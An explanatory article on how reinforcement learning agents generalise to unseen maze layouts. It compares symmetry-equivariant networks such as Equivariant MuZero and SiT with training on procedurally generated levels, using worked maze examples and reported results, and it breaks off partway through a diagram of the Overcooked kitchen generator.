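# Symmetry-equivariant reinforcement learning agents on unseen layouts, and what procedurally generated training can add

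## Layouts, symmetries and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers use this method to train agents to play games, steer robots and find routes through mazes. A well-documented weakness of these agents is that they often fail to transfer their skill to places they haven't trained in. An agent that runs one maze perfectly may get lost when someone moves a wall or rotates the map.

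One remedy uses symmetry. A maze turned on its side is still the same maze, and an engineer can build the agent's neural network so that rotating the image rotates the chosen move in the same way. Such an agent is called equivariant. Equivariance determines how the agent behaves in rotated copies of mazes it knows, but not in mazes with a new arrangement of walls. Another remedy is to train the agent on many computer-generated mazes in the hope that it learns something general. A small example and a few exact terms will help compare the two.

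### One maze, then many

Take a maze of nine squares, where S marks the start, G the goal, # a wall and a dot open floor:

```
S # G
. # .
. . .
```

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, here the seven squares without a wall. Its actions are the moves up, down, left and right. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. In this maze every move succeeds unless a wall or the outer edge blocks it, in which case the agent stays put. A reward function R(s, a) is 1 for the move that reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other move. A discount γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

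A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. In the little maze, the best policy is to move down twice, right twice, then up twice. The reward arrives on the sixth move, so with γ = 0.9 the start has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The square just below the goal has a value of 1, and values shrink by a tenth with each step back along the corridor.

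An agent could solve this maze by memorising six moves, so generalisation matters only when there are many mazes. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the model that most researchers now use for that case. A contextual MDP is a set of contexts and a rule that assigns an MDP to each one. The environment picks a context at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device. In a maze task, the context is the layout, meaning the positions of the walls, start and goal.

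Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write the model slightly differently, splitting each state into a pair (c, s′) in which the context c is fixed for the episode and s′ may change. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a version of this form and state the underlying condition that the probability of moving between states with different contexts is zero, so an agent cannot pass from one maze into another. Their definition does not specify whether the agent observes the context. An agent that receives a picture of the whole maze can see the layout, whereas a robot with a range sensor detects only nearby walls. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of how learned models of the world transfer, still describes this framework as the one most work in the area uses.

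The contexts usually come from a program. Procedural content generation, a technique from video games, creates levels, maps or quests by algorithm. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) describes using it in machine learning to produce extra training situations. A generator typically takes a random seed and some parameters and returns a layout. In the maze library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, for example, the user sets the seed, the size and number of mazes, and the algorithm and its settings.

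A toy generator for the nine-square maze could pick two squares at random as walls, keep the result only if exactly one route joins every pair of open squares, and then place the start and goal on two different open squares. Ten wall arrangements pass the check, and each leaves 42 ways to place the start and goal, so the generator can produce 420 layouts.

### What a quarter-turn does

Here is the maze again, beside the same maze after a quarter-turn clockwise:

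```
S # G        . . S
. # .        . # #
. . .        . . G
```

The best route on the right is left, left, down, down, right, right. Every "down" has become "left", every "right" has become "down", and every "up" has become "right". In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) build this equivalence into a planning agent.

Group theory is the mathematics of such transformations. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another member of the set, bracketing a chain of them differently doesn't change the result, one member does nothing, and each member can be undone by a member of the set. The turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form the group C₄. A 90° turn followed by a 180° turn is a 270° turn, and a further 90° turn returns the maze to its starting position. The right group depends on the task. A square grid fits onto itself only after quarter-turns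 and mirror reflections, while the simulated robot arm in Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, can sit at any angle around its target, so C₄ is only a small part of its symmetry group.

The orbit of a layout is the set of all its transformed copies. An orbit can be smaller than the group, because some layouts look the same after a turn. Its size equals the number of transformations in the group divided by the number that leave the layout unchanged. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this theorem in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* to work out how far symmetry shrinks a learning problem. In the toy generator, the ten wall arrangements fall into two orbits of four and one orbit of two. The arrangements in the orbit of two have walls on opposite sides of the centre square,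 so a half-turn leaves them unchanged. Once the start and goal are added, only the 0° turn leaves a layout unchanged, so the 420 layouts fall into 105 orbits of four.

A function f is invariant when f(g x) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x, so that turning the input leaves the output alone. It is equivariant when

f(g x) = g f(x),

so that turning the input first and applying f afterwards gives the same result as applying f first and turning the output. The symbol g stands for the same turn on both sides, but it acts on different things. On the left it turns a picture of a maze. On the right it turns an action, sending "down" to "left". van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use separate letters for the two operations, and note that invariance is the special case in which the operation on the output does nothing.

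The optimal value function for the maze is invariant, so the start has a value of 0.59 in every orientation of the map. The policy should be equivariant. If it gives "down" a probability of 0.85 at the start and each other move 0.05, then on the turned map it must give "left" 0.85 and each other move 0.05.

All this assumes that the environment has the symmetry, which means R(g s, g a) = R(s, a) and T(g s′ | g s, g a) = T(s′ | s, a) for every rotation g. If a draught pushed the agent towards the bottom of the page, it would break the symmetry, and the rotated maze would be a different problem with a different best route. Even in a perfectly symmetric environment, an ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from data. Deac and colleagues point out that without enough data, most deep reinforcement learning agents act differently in equivalent states.

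Equivariance ties together a policy's behaviour on the members of an orbit, but it does not make the policy good. An agent that picks all four moves with equal probability wanders, yet it satisfies the equation exactly. An equivariant agent that has mastered one of the 420 toy layouts has also mastered the other three in its orbit, but the equation does not link its behaviour on the remaining 416 to what it has learned.

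### Measuring transfer to new layouts

Researchers measure generalisation by training an agent on one set of contexts and testing it on another. Zero-shot transfer is performance on the test contexts without any further training. Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to use its memory of the current episode, so an agent may explore an unfamiliar maze and act on what it finds, but it may not practise the maze over several episodes.

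The generalisation gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap(π) = average return on training contexts − average return on test contexts.

An agent that averages 0.70 on its training mazes and 0.45 on new ones has a gap of 0.25. Kirk and colleagues warn that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere, and that the two sets of contexts may differ in difficulty. For example, the best possible return on the maze at the top of this section is 0.59, because the goal is six moves away. On a maze with the goal four moves away, it is 0.73. An agent that trained on the longer maze and played both perfectly would have a gap of −0.14 because the second goal is closer, not because of how well the agent generalises. Kirk and colleagues advise judging methods by test performance and reporting the gap as a supplement, chiefly for users who need assurance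 that performance will not drop after deployment.

### Four kinds of test layout

A good score "on unseen layouts" can mean quite different things, depending on which layouts the researchers chose. If the maze on the far left belongs to the training set, each of the other four is unseen:

```
training    new start    turned copy    same generator    other generator
S # G       . # G        . . S          S . .             S # G
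. # .       . # .        . # #          # . #             . . .
. . .       S . .        . . G          . . G             . . .
```

**A training layout with a new start** is normally the mildest test. The agent passes through the bottom-left square on its way to the goal, so it has already practised from there. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a context reachable if the agent could have encountered its starting state during training. In their Four Rooms maze, a context is reachable exactly when its doorways and goal match those of some training context. A new start can still be out-of-distribution, meaning that the training distribution would never or hardly ever produce it. The maze-solving networks in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) trained only on mazes that began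 at a dead end, so a start in mid-corridor was out-of-distribution for them.

**A transformed copy of a training layout** may be in-distribution or out-of-distribution, depending on the generator. The toy generator has no preferred direction and produces the turned maze as often as the original, so the copy is in-distribution. A generator that always put the start in the left-hand column would never produce it. If the environment has the symmetry, an equivariant agent handles the copy equally well in both cases, but the difference matters a good deal for an ordinary agent.

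In most papers, a held-out level is **a new layout from the same generator**. The researcher sets some seeds aside and tests on the layouts they produce. These layouts are usually in-distribution, even if they look odd, because seeds are arbitrary labels and the training and test layouts are drawn from the same pool. The exception is when the researcher filters the held-out layouts, for example by keeping only those with long routes, which changes the pool.

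Generalising to in-distribution layouts can still be hard, depending largely on how many layouts the agent trained on. Kirk and colleagues argue that when training covers everything the generator can produce except a few held-out seeds, the test checks for little more than memorising. A small training set makes the test more demanding, which is why the Procgen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), trains agents on a few hundred levels and tests them on the full range. An agent that trained on five of the 420 toy layouts has seen at most half of the ten wall arrangements. Weltevrede and colleagues likewise class their held-out contexts as in-distribution and add that generalising to them can be very challenging.

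**A layout from a different generator** is the clearest out-of-distribution case. The maze on the far right has a single wall and several routes to the goal, so the toy generator, which only makes mazes with exactly one route, could not produce it. Real maze algorithms often differ in how frequently they produce a given kind of maze. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a study of language models that solve mazes, trained its models only on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which builds loop-free mazes from random walks, and treated every other algorithm as out-of-distribution. One of these, randomised depth-first search, also makes loop-free mazes but favours long corridors with few branches, which Wilson's algorithm can produce but seldom does. In robot navigation, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained policies on scattered obstacles, corridor mazes, irregular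 passages or tile-built floor plans, and tested each policy on new maps from all four generators.

Researchers disagree about what enables an agent to generalise from its training layouts to unseen ones. One view, which van der Pol and colleagues developed for deep reinforcement learning, is that designers should build known symmetries into the network so that the agent need not relearn the same behaviour for every rotated or mirrored copy of a layout. Another, which Cobbe and colleagues put forward with their benchmark, is that agents generalise when they train on enough varied layouts, which a generator can supply. Others focus on exploration and planning. Weltevrede and colleagues improved results on unseen layouts by having the agent explore at the start of each training episode, and Jestel and colleagues did so by giving a robot's policy directions from a path planner.

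## The case for building the symmetry into the agent

If a task stays the same under rotation, at least one of its optimal policies provably rotates with it. Designers can therefore restrict an agent to policies with this symmetry and still keep an optimal one. The agent then has fewer policies to search and should need less experience to find a good one.

### Why a symmetric task has a symmetric solution

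*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) calls a task a group-invariant MDP if it meets the two symmetry conditions introduced earlier, R(g s, g a) = R(s, a) and T(g s′ | g s, g a) = T(s′ | s, a).

For mazes, the state s has to include the whole layout, so that g turns the walls and the goal along with the agent. A single group-invariant MDP then covers all the mazes, and g takes a state in one maze to the matching state in the turned maze. Wang and colleagues applied the definition to a robot arm that handles objects on a table. The transitions meet the condition because the laws of motion don't depend on which way the table faces, but the designer has to choose a reward that is also independent of the table's direction.

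The proof uses Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow.

Now write the same equation for the turned pair (g s, g a). Because g can be undone, every possible next state is g s′ for exactly one s′, and every possible next action is g a′ for exactly one a′. The equation becomes

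Q(g s, g a) = R(g s, g a) + γ Σ T(g s′ | g s, g a) max Q(g s′, g a′).

The two symmetry conditions allow us to replace the turned reward and transition probabilities with the original ones:

Q(g s, g a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(g s′, g a′).

So the function that assigns Q(g s, g a) to each pair (s, a) satisfies the same Bellman equation as Q itself. That equation has only one bounded solution. If d is the smallest bound on the difference between two bounded solutions, the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. Therefore Q(g s, g a) = Q(s, a). The value of a state is the largest Q-value over its actions, so V(g s) = V(s) as well.

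The nine-square maze provides a check. On the square just below the goal, "up" has a Q-value of 1. "Left" runs into a wall and "right" into the outer edge, so each wastes a move and has a Q-value of 0.9. "Down" leads away from the goal and has a Q-value of 0.81. After the maze is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, the same square lies to the left of the goal and each value has moved with its action, so "right" has a Q-value of 1, "up" and "down" have 0.9, and "left" has 0.81.

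The best actions therefore turn with the maze too: if a is best in s, then g a is best in g s. Wang and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy is equivariant. This holds when every state has a single best action, but when actions tie, some optimal policies lack the symmetry. For example, if an agent is halfway between two goals in a straight corridor, a half-turn leaves the state unchanged but swaps left and right, so an equivariant policy must give both moves the same probability. A policy that always goes left earns just as much but is not equivariant. Choosing uniformly at random among the best actions is always both optimal and equivariant, so every group-invariant MDP has at least one optimal policy that is equivariant.

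Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* that an equivariant policy has an invariant value function, and that picking the best action under an invariant Q-function gives an equivariant policy. An algorithm that starts with a symmetric function and alternates between evaluating and improving its policy will therefore reach an optimum without leaving the set of symmetric functions. This assumes that the algorithm represents every function exactly. Neural networks only approximate them, so for deep reinforcement learning the result is a reason to build in the symmetry, but experiments have to show how well it works.

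### Turning the result into a network

van der Pol and colleagues brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning with MDP homomorphic networks. An MDP homomorphism is a map that merges equivalent state-action pairs, which produces a smaller MDP with the same essential structure. A policy for the small MDP can be copied back to the original, and van der Pol and colleagues showed that the result is equivariant when the merged pairs are transformed copies of each other. They then gave a recipe for networks that can represent only such policies.

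Their recipe works one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If L transforms the input and K transforms the output, the layer is equivariant when K W = W L for every transformation in the group. Any matrix can be made to satisfy this by averaging:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K⁻¹ W L,

where the sum runs over the group and |G| is the number of transformations in it. Stacking equivariant layers, with suitable functions between them, gives an equivariant network.

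CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, shows how building in a symmetry constrains the weights. The input is the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A mirror reflection reverses the sign of all four numbers and swaps the two pushes. A layer that scores the pushes directly from the input has four weights for "left" and four for "right", leaving constant terms aside. Averaging over the reflection forces the weights for "right" to be the negatives of those for "left", so only four of the eight remain free. What the agent learns about a pole falling to the left therefore also applies to a pole falling to the right.

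Van der Pol and colleagues found that their equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, on the video game Pong and on a small grid where the agent chases a moving target. On Pong they also beat two forms of data augmentation, in which an ordinary network receives mirrored copies of its data. This may be because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a network trained with augmentation has to learn the symmetry on top of the task, and learns it only approximately. The gain was much smaller on another game, Breakout, and the Pong comparison covered only the first 15 million frames, when a typical run lasts 50 to 200 million. All of these results measure the speed of learning rather than performance on new layouts.

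### How much experience symmetry can save

Theorists have since tried to calculate the saving. Mazouz and colleagues count the episodes in which a learner's policy falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance ε. They assume that states and actions are finite in number, that every episode has the same length H, that the learner knows the rewards but not the transitions, and that the symmetry is exact. Without using symmetry, a known bound on the count, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, grows in proportion to

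H² C |S × A| ln(1/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here |S × A| is the number of state-action pairs, and C is the largest number of states that can follow any one pair. A learner that uses the symmetry can treat equivalent pairs as one, so the bound shrinks with the number of pairs it still has to tell apart.

For the toy generator, a state consists of the walls, the goal and the agent's position. There are 420 states in which the agent has not reached the goal, and four moves in each, which gives 1,680 state-action pairs. Quarter-turns group these pairs into 420 orbits of four, so the learner has a quarter as many to explore.

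In their general theorem, Mazouz and colleagues divide by a larger number than this, the product of the orbit sizes of the states, the actions and the possible next states. For the toy mazes, the states and actions alone would give a factor of 16 and leave 105 pairs, one for each orbit of states. The agent would then have only one action in each state and nothing to decide. This factor is too large because a turn moves the state and the action together, so an orbit of pairs can have no more members than the group. Cioba and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the orbits of state-action pairs directly. The theorem of Mazouz and colleagues does give the right factor for pairs in their main example, a ring of N cells, because rotating the ring leaves the actions unchanged, and their upper bound there falls by a factor of N. They also derive a lower bound that shrinks by the same factor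 on the ring, and extend the upper bound to continuous spaces, provided that rewards and transitions vary smoothly.

The ring also served as an experiment. Each cell is safe, holds a mine or is the goal, and the agent moves one or two cells in either direction. In the symmetric version, the program relabels the cells so that the goal is always in the same place, which removes the symmetry before the network receives the input. With 5 cells, the ordinary agent took 281 steps to learn and the symmetric one took 290. With 30 cells, the ordinary agent took 3,016 steps and the symmetric one 997, and with 40 cells they took 177,334 and 2,157. The symmetric agent's advantage grew with the size of the ring, as the theory suggests, but unevenly, from about threefold at 30 cells to 82-fold at 40. The theory's bounds describe how difficulty scales for a particular kind of algorithm and do not predict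 how long a given network will take to learn.

On Rubik's cubes, Mazouz and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an MDP homomorphic network built for the 24 rotations of the whole cube. Both solved every 2 × 2 cube in the test. On the 5 × 5 cube, the ordinary network had a success rate of 43% and the homomorphic network 81%. Relabelling each cube into a standard orientation did about as well, at 84%, so the benefit came from using the symmetry rather than from the homomorphic network's particular design.

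Cioba and colleagues obtain a similar improvement for kernel-based learners, which estimate the value of an action from similar actions they have already tried. The kernel is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. Averaging it over a group makes the learner treat a state-action pair and its rotated copies as the same. Their bound on regret, the total return lost by not playing optimally from the start, then falls by a factor of |G|. They assume that the designer knows the symmetry and that the rewards and transitions are smooth functions that share it.

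### A planning agent that turns with the maze

The networks described so far choose an action directly. MuZero, a game-playing agent developed at DeepMind, learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible futures before each move. This search might favour one direction even if every network in the agent is equivariant. Deac and colleagues proved that the search can avoid this, and built Equivariant MuZero.

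MuZero's encoder turns a picture of the maze into a latent state, an array of numbers that the agent uses for planning. Equivariant MuZero keeps four such arrays, one for each orientation of the maze. Write r for a quarter-turn clockwise and h for an ordinary image-processing network. The latent state is

z = (h(s), h(r s), h(r² s), h(r³ s)) = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄).

If the input is the turned maze r s, the same formula gives (h(r s), h(r² s), h(r³ s), h(s)), which is (z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁), because four quarter-turns return the maze to its original orientation. Turning the maze therefore shifts the four arrays by one place, with the first going to the end, without changing their contents. h can be any network, because the equivariance comes from how the four copies are arranged.

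The other parts of the agent preserve this structure:

- **Transition.** This part predicts the next latent state. The agent encodes the action in four orientations as well, then applies one shared network to each matching pair of latent array and encoded action. If the inputs shift by one place, so do the outputs. Deac and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which the network receives all four pairs for each output but in a shifted order. They used the stricter one in MiniPacman and the looser one in Chaser, where they had more data.
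- **Policy.** The probability of a move is the average of four estimates, P(a | z) = ¼ [p(a | z₁) + p(r a | z₂) + p(r² a | z₃) + p(r³ a | z₄)]. To judge "down", the agent takes the probability of "down" from the first array and of "left" from the second, because "down" has become "left" in the turned copy. If the four estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, "down" gets 0.8. On the turned maze the same four numbers appear in a different order for "left", which also gets 0.8.
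- **Reward and value.** The agent adds up one estimate from each array, pairing it with the turned action in the case of the reward. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the result is invariant. In an earlier version, Deac and colleagues summed the arrays before applying the network, which is invariant for the same reason.

### Why the search preserves the symmetry

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current latent state, it simulates a sequence of moves with its learned model, estimates the return and updates its records. It repeats this many times. For each latent state z and action a, it records the number of times it has tried the action, N(z, a), and the average return that followed, Q(z, a). At each step of a simulation it picks the action with the highest score:

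Q(z, a) + c · P(a | z) · √(total tries at z) / (1 + N(z, a)).

An action scores well if it has led to high returns, if the policy network assigns it a high probability, or if the search has rarely tried it. The factor c depends only on the total number of tries at z.

Deac and colleagues compare two searches, one from a maze and one from its rotated copy. They prove by induction that the visit count N and value estimate Q for action a at state z in the first search always equal those for the rotated action g a at the rotated state g z in the second.

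1. Before the first simulation, all the records are zero, so they match.
2. Suppose that they match after some number of simulations. The encoder is equivariant, so the turned search starts from the turned latent state. Every quantity in the score for g a at g z equals its counterpart for a at z, so if the original search picks a, the turned search picks g a.
3. The transition network is equivariant, so the two searches arrive at matching latent states. The argument in step 2 applies again, and the whole simulated path in one search is the turned copy of the path in the other.
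4. The reward and value networks are invariant, so both paths have the same estimated return. The searches make the same update to matching records, and the records still match.

The argument holds for any symmetry group, provided that the networks are equivariant to it.

In step 2, breaking ties by a fixed order can violate the symmetry. Suppose "up" and "left" tie for the top score, and the program takes whichever comes first in the list up, right, down, left. It picks "up". In the turned maze, the tie is between "right" and "up", and the program picks "up" again, although the matching choice is "right". Ties are common because the formula gives every action at an untried latent state a score of zero. Deac and colleagues therefore propose breaking ties at random. The probabilities then turn with the maze, though individual draws may not. The same is true of MuZero's moves in the game, which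 it samples according to the visit counts. Two runs on a maze and its turned copy can therefore take different routes, but each route is as likely as its turned counterpart.

### What happened on rotated and different maps

Deac and colleagues tested the agent on two maze games. In the smaller one, MiniPacman, they trained it on only five maps, each 14 by 14 squares. They measured performance in three settings: the training maps with random starting positions, rotated copies of those maps, and new maps that were not rotations of them. They ran each version of the agent with three random seeds and presented the scores as curves.

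Equivariant MuZero earned about as much reward on rotated maps as on the training maps, as the theorem implies, while standard MuZero did much worse on the rotated maps. The equivariant agent's performance also carried over to the different maps, where standard MuZero fell well behind, although the theorem does not predict an advantage there.

Deac and colleagues then replaced parts of the equivariant agent with ordinary ones, one at a time. Replacing the policy network made little difference, but replacing the encoder reduced the agent's performance to that of standard MuZero, even though the transition model still had its four-part structure. This makes sense because the shared transition network relies on the four arrays holding the same maze in four orientations. Nothing makes an ordinary encoder arrange its output that way, so shifting the arrays no longer corresponds to turning the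 maze. The policy network may matter less because it only guides the search, which also uses the predicted rewards and values.

The advantage shrank when the agents had more maps to learn from. Deac and colleagues report that the differences diminished with at least 20 times more maps, but in their conclusion they write 100 times more data. The second figure may come from the total number of maps, since 20 times five is 100. Either way, the clearest evidence for the method comes from a setting with very few training layouts.

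Chaser, the larger game, is part of the Procgen benchmark. The agents trained on 500 mazes, and the equivariant design again beat the standard one throughout. Deac and colleagues suggest that with so many training mazes, a rotated maze was not much easier for the agents than any other unseen maze. They kept an ordinary policy network because Chaser's action set is more complicated, so the agent was not fully equivariant. The result is evidence that partial symmetry can help, but it does not confirm the theorem's guarantee, which does not apply to this agent.

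### Why symmetry can help on maps that are not rotations

Deac and colleagues attribute the improvement on different maps to the agent having fewer functions to choose from. In the toy mazes, a deterministic policy picks one of four moves in each of 420 states, which allows 4⁴²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁵³. In an equivariant policy, the move in one state of each orbit determines the moves in the rest, which leaves 4¹⁰⁵ policies, or about 10⁶³. Many of the excluded policies fit the training mazes by accident, for example by moving down in every corridor because the training corridors ran that way.

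A smaller set is not enough by itself, because an agent that stored its policy as a table, with a separate entry for each orbit, would have learned nothing about orbits it had never visited. A neural network uses the same weights for every maze, so training on one maze can change its behaviour on another. In Equivariant MuZero, the network h processes each training map in all four orientations, so five maps give it 20 pictures to learn from. If the training maps contain a dead end that opens upwards, h also has to handle dead ends that open downwards, left and right. A new map made of such pieces is then more familiar, even if the whole map is not a rotation of any training map. This also fits the way the advantage shrinks with more training maps, since a large set is likely to contain dead ends facing every way already.

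The smaller set is safe only while the task has the symmetry. If something breaks the symmetry, the restriction may exclude every good policy.

Cioba and colleagues found that building in symmetry helped on new layouts even when the training layouts varied. They used a version of Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and generated a new arrangement of four holes and a starting point for each of 2,000 training episodes. They compared an ordinary kernel with one averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of a square, testing both on 40 randomly generated layouts. Averaged over 20 seeds, the symmetric kernel earned higher returns throughout. Both were still improving at the end, so the experiment shows that the symmetric kernel learned faster, but not whether the ordinary one would have caught up. The method is also practical only for small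 problems, because the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of samples.

### A symmetric transformer on new levels

*SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024) tested symmetry on a wider range of unseen levels. Its Symmetry-Invariant Transformer is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to the others. An ordinary vision transformer has to learn how the patches are arranged, whereas SiT uses shared weights that depend on the distances and angles between patches, which rotations preserve. It does this both for the pixels near each patch and for the whole image.

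The agents trained on the two easier difficulty levels of LavaCrossing, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. They were then tested with the picture rotated, the goal moved or the difficulty raised. The moves are left, right, forward and backward, and the picture shows which way the agent faces. An invariant network suits this set-up because the correct move has the same label when the picture and the agent turn together. The table gives the average reward over 200 episodes for SiT, an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and a standard vision transformer (ViT).

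| Test | SiT | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training level | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Medium training level | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Rotated picture | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Goal in top-right corner | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal in bottom-left corner | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Goal in random place | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder level | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Symmetry helped when the positions of things changed, but gave no visible help when the route became harder. The CNN failed completely on rotated pictures, while SiT scored almost as well as on the easy training level. SiT also did much better than the CNN when the goal moved to a new corner, which Weissenbacher and colleagues count among the tests without rotational symmetry, but it still failed most of the time when the goal was placed at random. On the harder level, which has more lava to cross, SiT scored slightly below the CNN,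 though rewards varied so much between episodes that the difference may be noise.

Weissenbacher and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games and tested them on 20 others. They compared three versions of their network: the invariant SiT, the equivariant SeT, and SieT, which combines the two. They also compared these with a CNN of similar size, an equivariant CNN, and a CNN with nine times as many weights, whose scores they took from earlier work. Scores are percentages, with 0% the minimum score and 100% the best achievable.

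| Game | CNN | Equivariant CNN | SiT | SeT | SieT | Large CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | 4.0 | 13.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| StarPilot | 36.3 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Fruitbot | 70.8 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| Chaser | 10.6 | 13.6 | 35.6 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 44.6 |
| Average | 30.4 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 48.2 |

On average, SiT and SieT did far better than the CNN of similar size and slightly better than the large one. SiT's lead over the smaller CNN falls from 19 points to 6 without CaveFlyer, the only one of the four games that Weissenbacher and colleagues consider strongly symmetric.

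The type of symmetry mattered as well. In CaveFlyer, the player steers a ship by turning and accelerating, so rotating the whole screen doesn't change which control to press. The invariant SiT scored 59.7 there, and the equivariant SeT only 4.6. In Chaser, moves are directions on the screen, so they have to rotate with the maze, and SeT scored 50.1 to SiT's 35.6. A designer who knows that a task has a symmetry must also work out how the actions transform under it.

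It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from symmetry. The equivariant CNN did better than the ordinary one in CaveFlyer and Chaser but worse in StarPilot and Fruitbot, and on average it had no advantage. SieT improved on the small CNN in all four games, including those with little symmetry to use. Its attention mechanism probably accounts for part of the difference. Weissenbacher and colleagues also ran a smaller SieT on all 16 Procgen games, where it again averaged higher than a CNN of the same size. In their implementation, these networks run two to five times slower than ordinary vision transformers of comparable size.

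## The case for training on many generated layouts

Rotating and mirroring a square map gives at most eight versions of it, all with the same basic arrangement of walls. A generator can supply millions of different arrangements, and an agent that trains on enough of them may learn to solve mazes in general. The designer doesn't need to know which symmetries the task has or how the actions transform under them. If the generator is equally likely to produce a layout in any orientation, training will include rotated layouts.

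### Memorised routes and general rules

An agent that trains on only one maze doesn't need to observe it, because it can memorize a sequence of moves. In the nine-square maze, the sequence down, down, right, right, up, up earns the full reward every time. The same sequence reaches the goal in only 144 of the toy generator's 420 layouts.

An agent could master all 420 layouts by storing a separate route for each, or by following a single rule, such as keeping one hand on the left-hand wall. The toy mazes have no loops, so this rule leads to the goal in all of them, though not always by the shortest route. Each new layout adds another route to store but doesn't make the rule any longer. An agent that trains on all 420 layouts can also practise the rule in every episode, whereas it can practise a particular route in only one episode out of 420, on average.

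Research on transformers supports this account, although it does not involve reinforcement learning. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks memorised more slowly as their training tasks became more varied, but they formed a general solution at about the same pace regardless of variety. With enough variety, the general solution formed first. The networks could probably also memorise only a limited number of tasks.

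In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers that had found a general solution to a regression task also kept moving closer to the memorised solution, and with some training sets they approached it faster than the general one. If reinforcement learning agents behave the same way, even a large set of layouts may not prevent memorisation when training runs long enough. A generator that makes a new layout for every episode avoids this problem because the agent hardly ever sees the same layout twice.

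### How a generator makes a layout

*Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* reviews several ways that game developers generate levels. A constructive generator follows fixed rules and finishes in one pass. A generate-and-test method makes a level, checks it and starts again if the level fails. A search-based method looks for levels that score well on some measure, often using an evolutionary algorithm. The toy maze generator uses generate-and-test.

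Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, built a mostly constructive generator for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The research version comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and most later studies used the same five hand-made kitchens. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

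The generator makes a new kitchen for two players as follows:

1. Pick one of the five original kitchens at random and remove everything except the walls and floor.
2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that the players can reach.
3. Put a second set of the same four objects on other walls.
4. Place the two players on empty floor. In two of the kitchens a barrier splits the floor, so each half gets one player.
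5. With a probability of one half, turn the kitchen a quarter-turn clockwise. Then add extra wall around it until it measures 9 by 9 squares.
6. Compare the positions of the objects with those in the kitchens reserved for testing. If they match, discard the kitchen and start again.

Here is the process for a small made-up kitchen, before the extra wall goes on. O marks onions, D plates, P a pot and S a serving point, and the players are 1 and 2:

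```
walls         first set     second set    players       quarter-turn
# # # # #     # P # # #     # P # P #     # P # P #     # O D #
# . . . #     # . . . S     D . . . S     D . 1 . S     S . . P
# . . . #     O . . . #     O . . . O     O . . 2 O     # . 1 #
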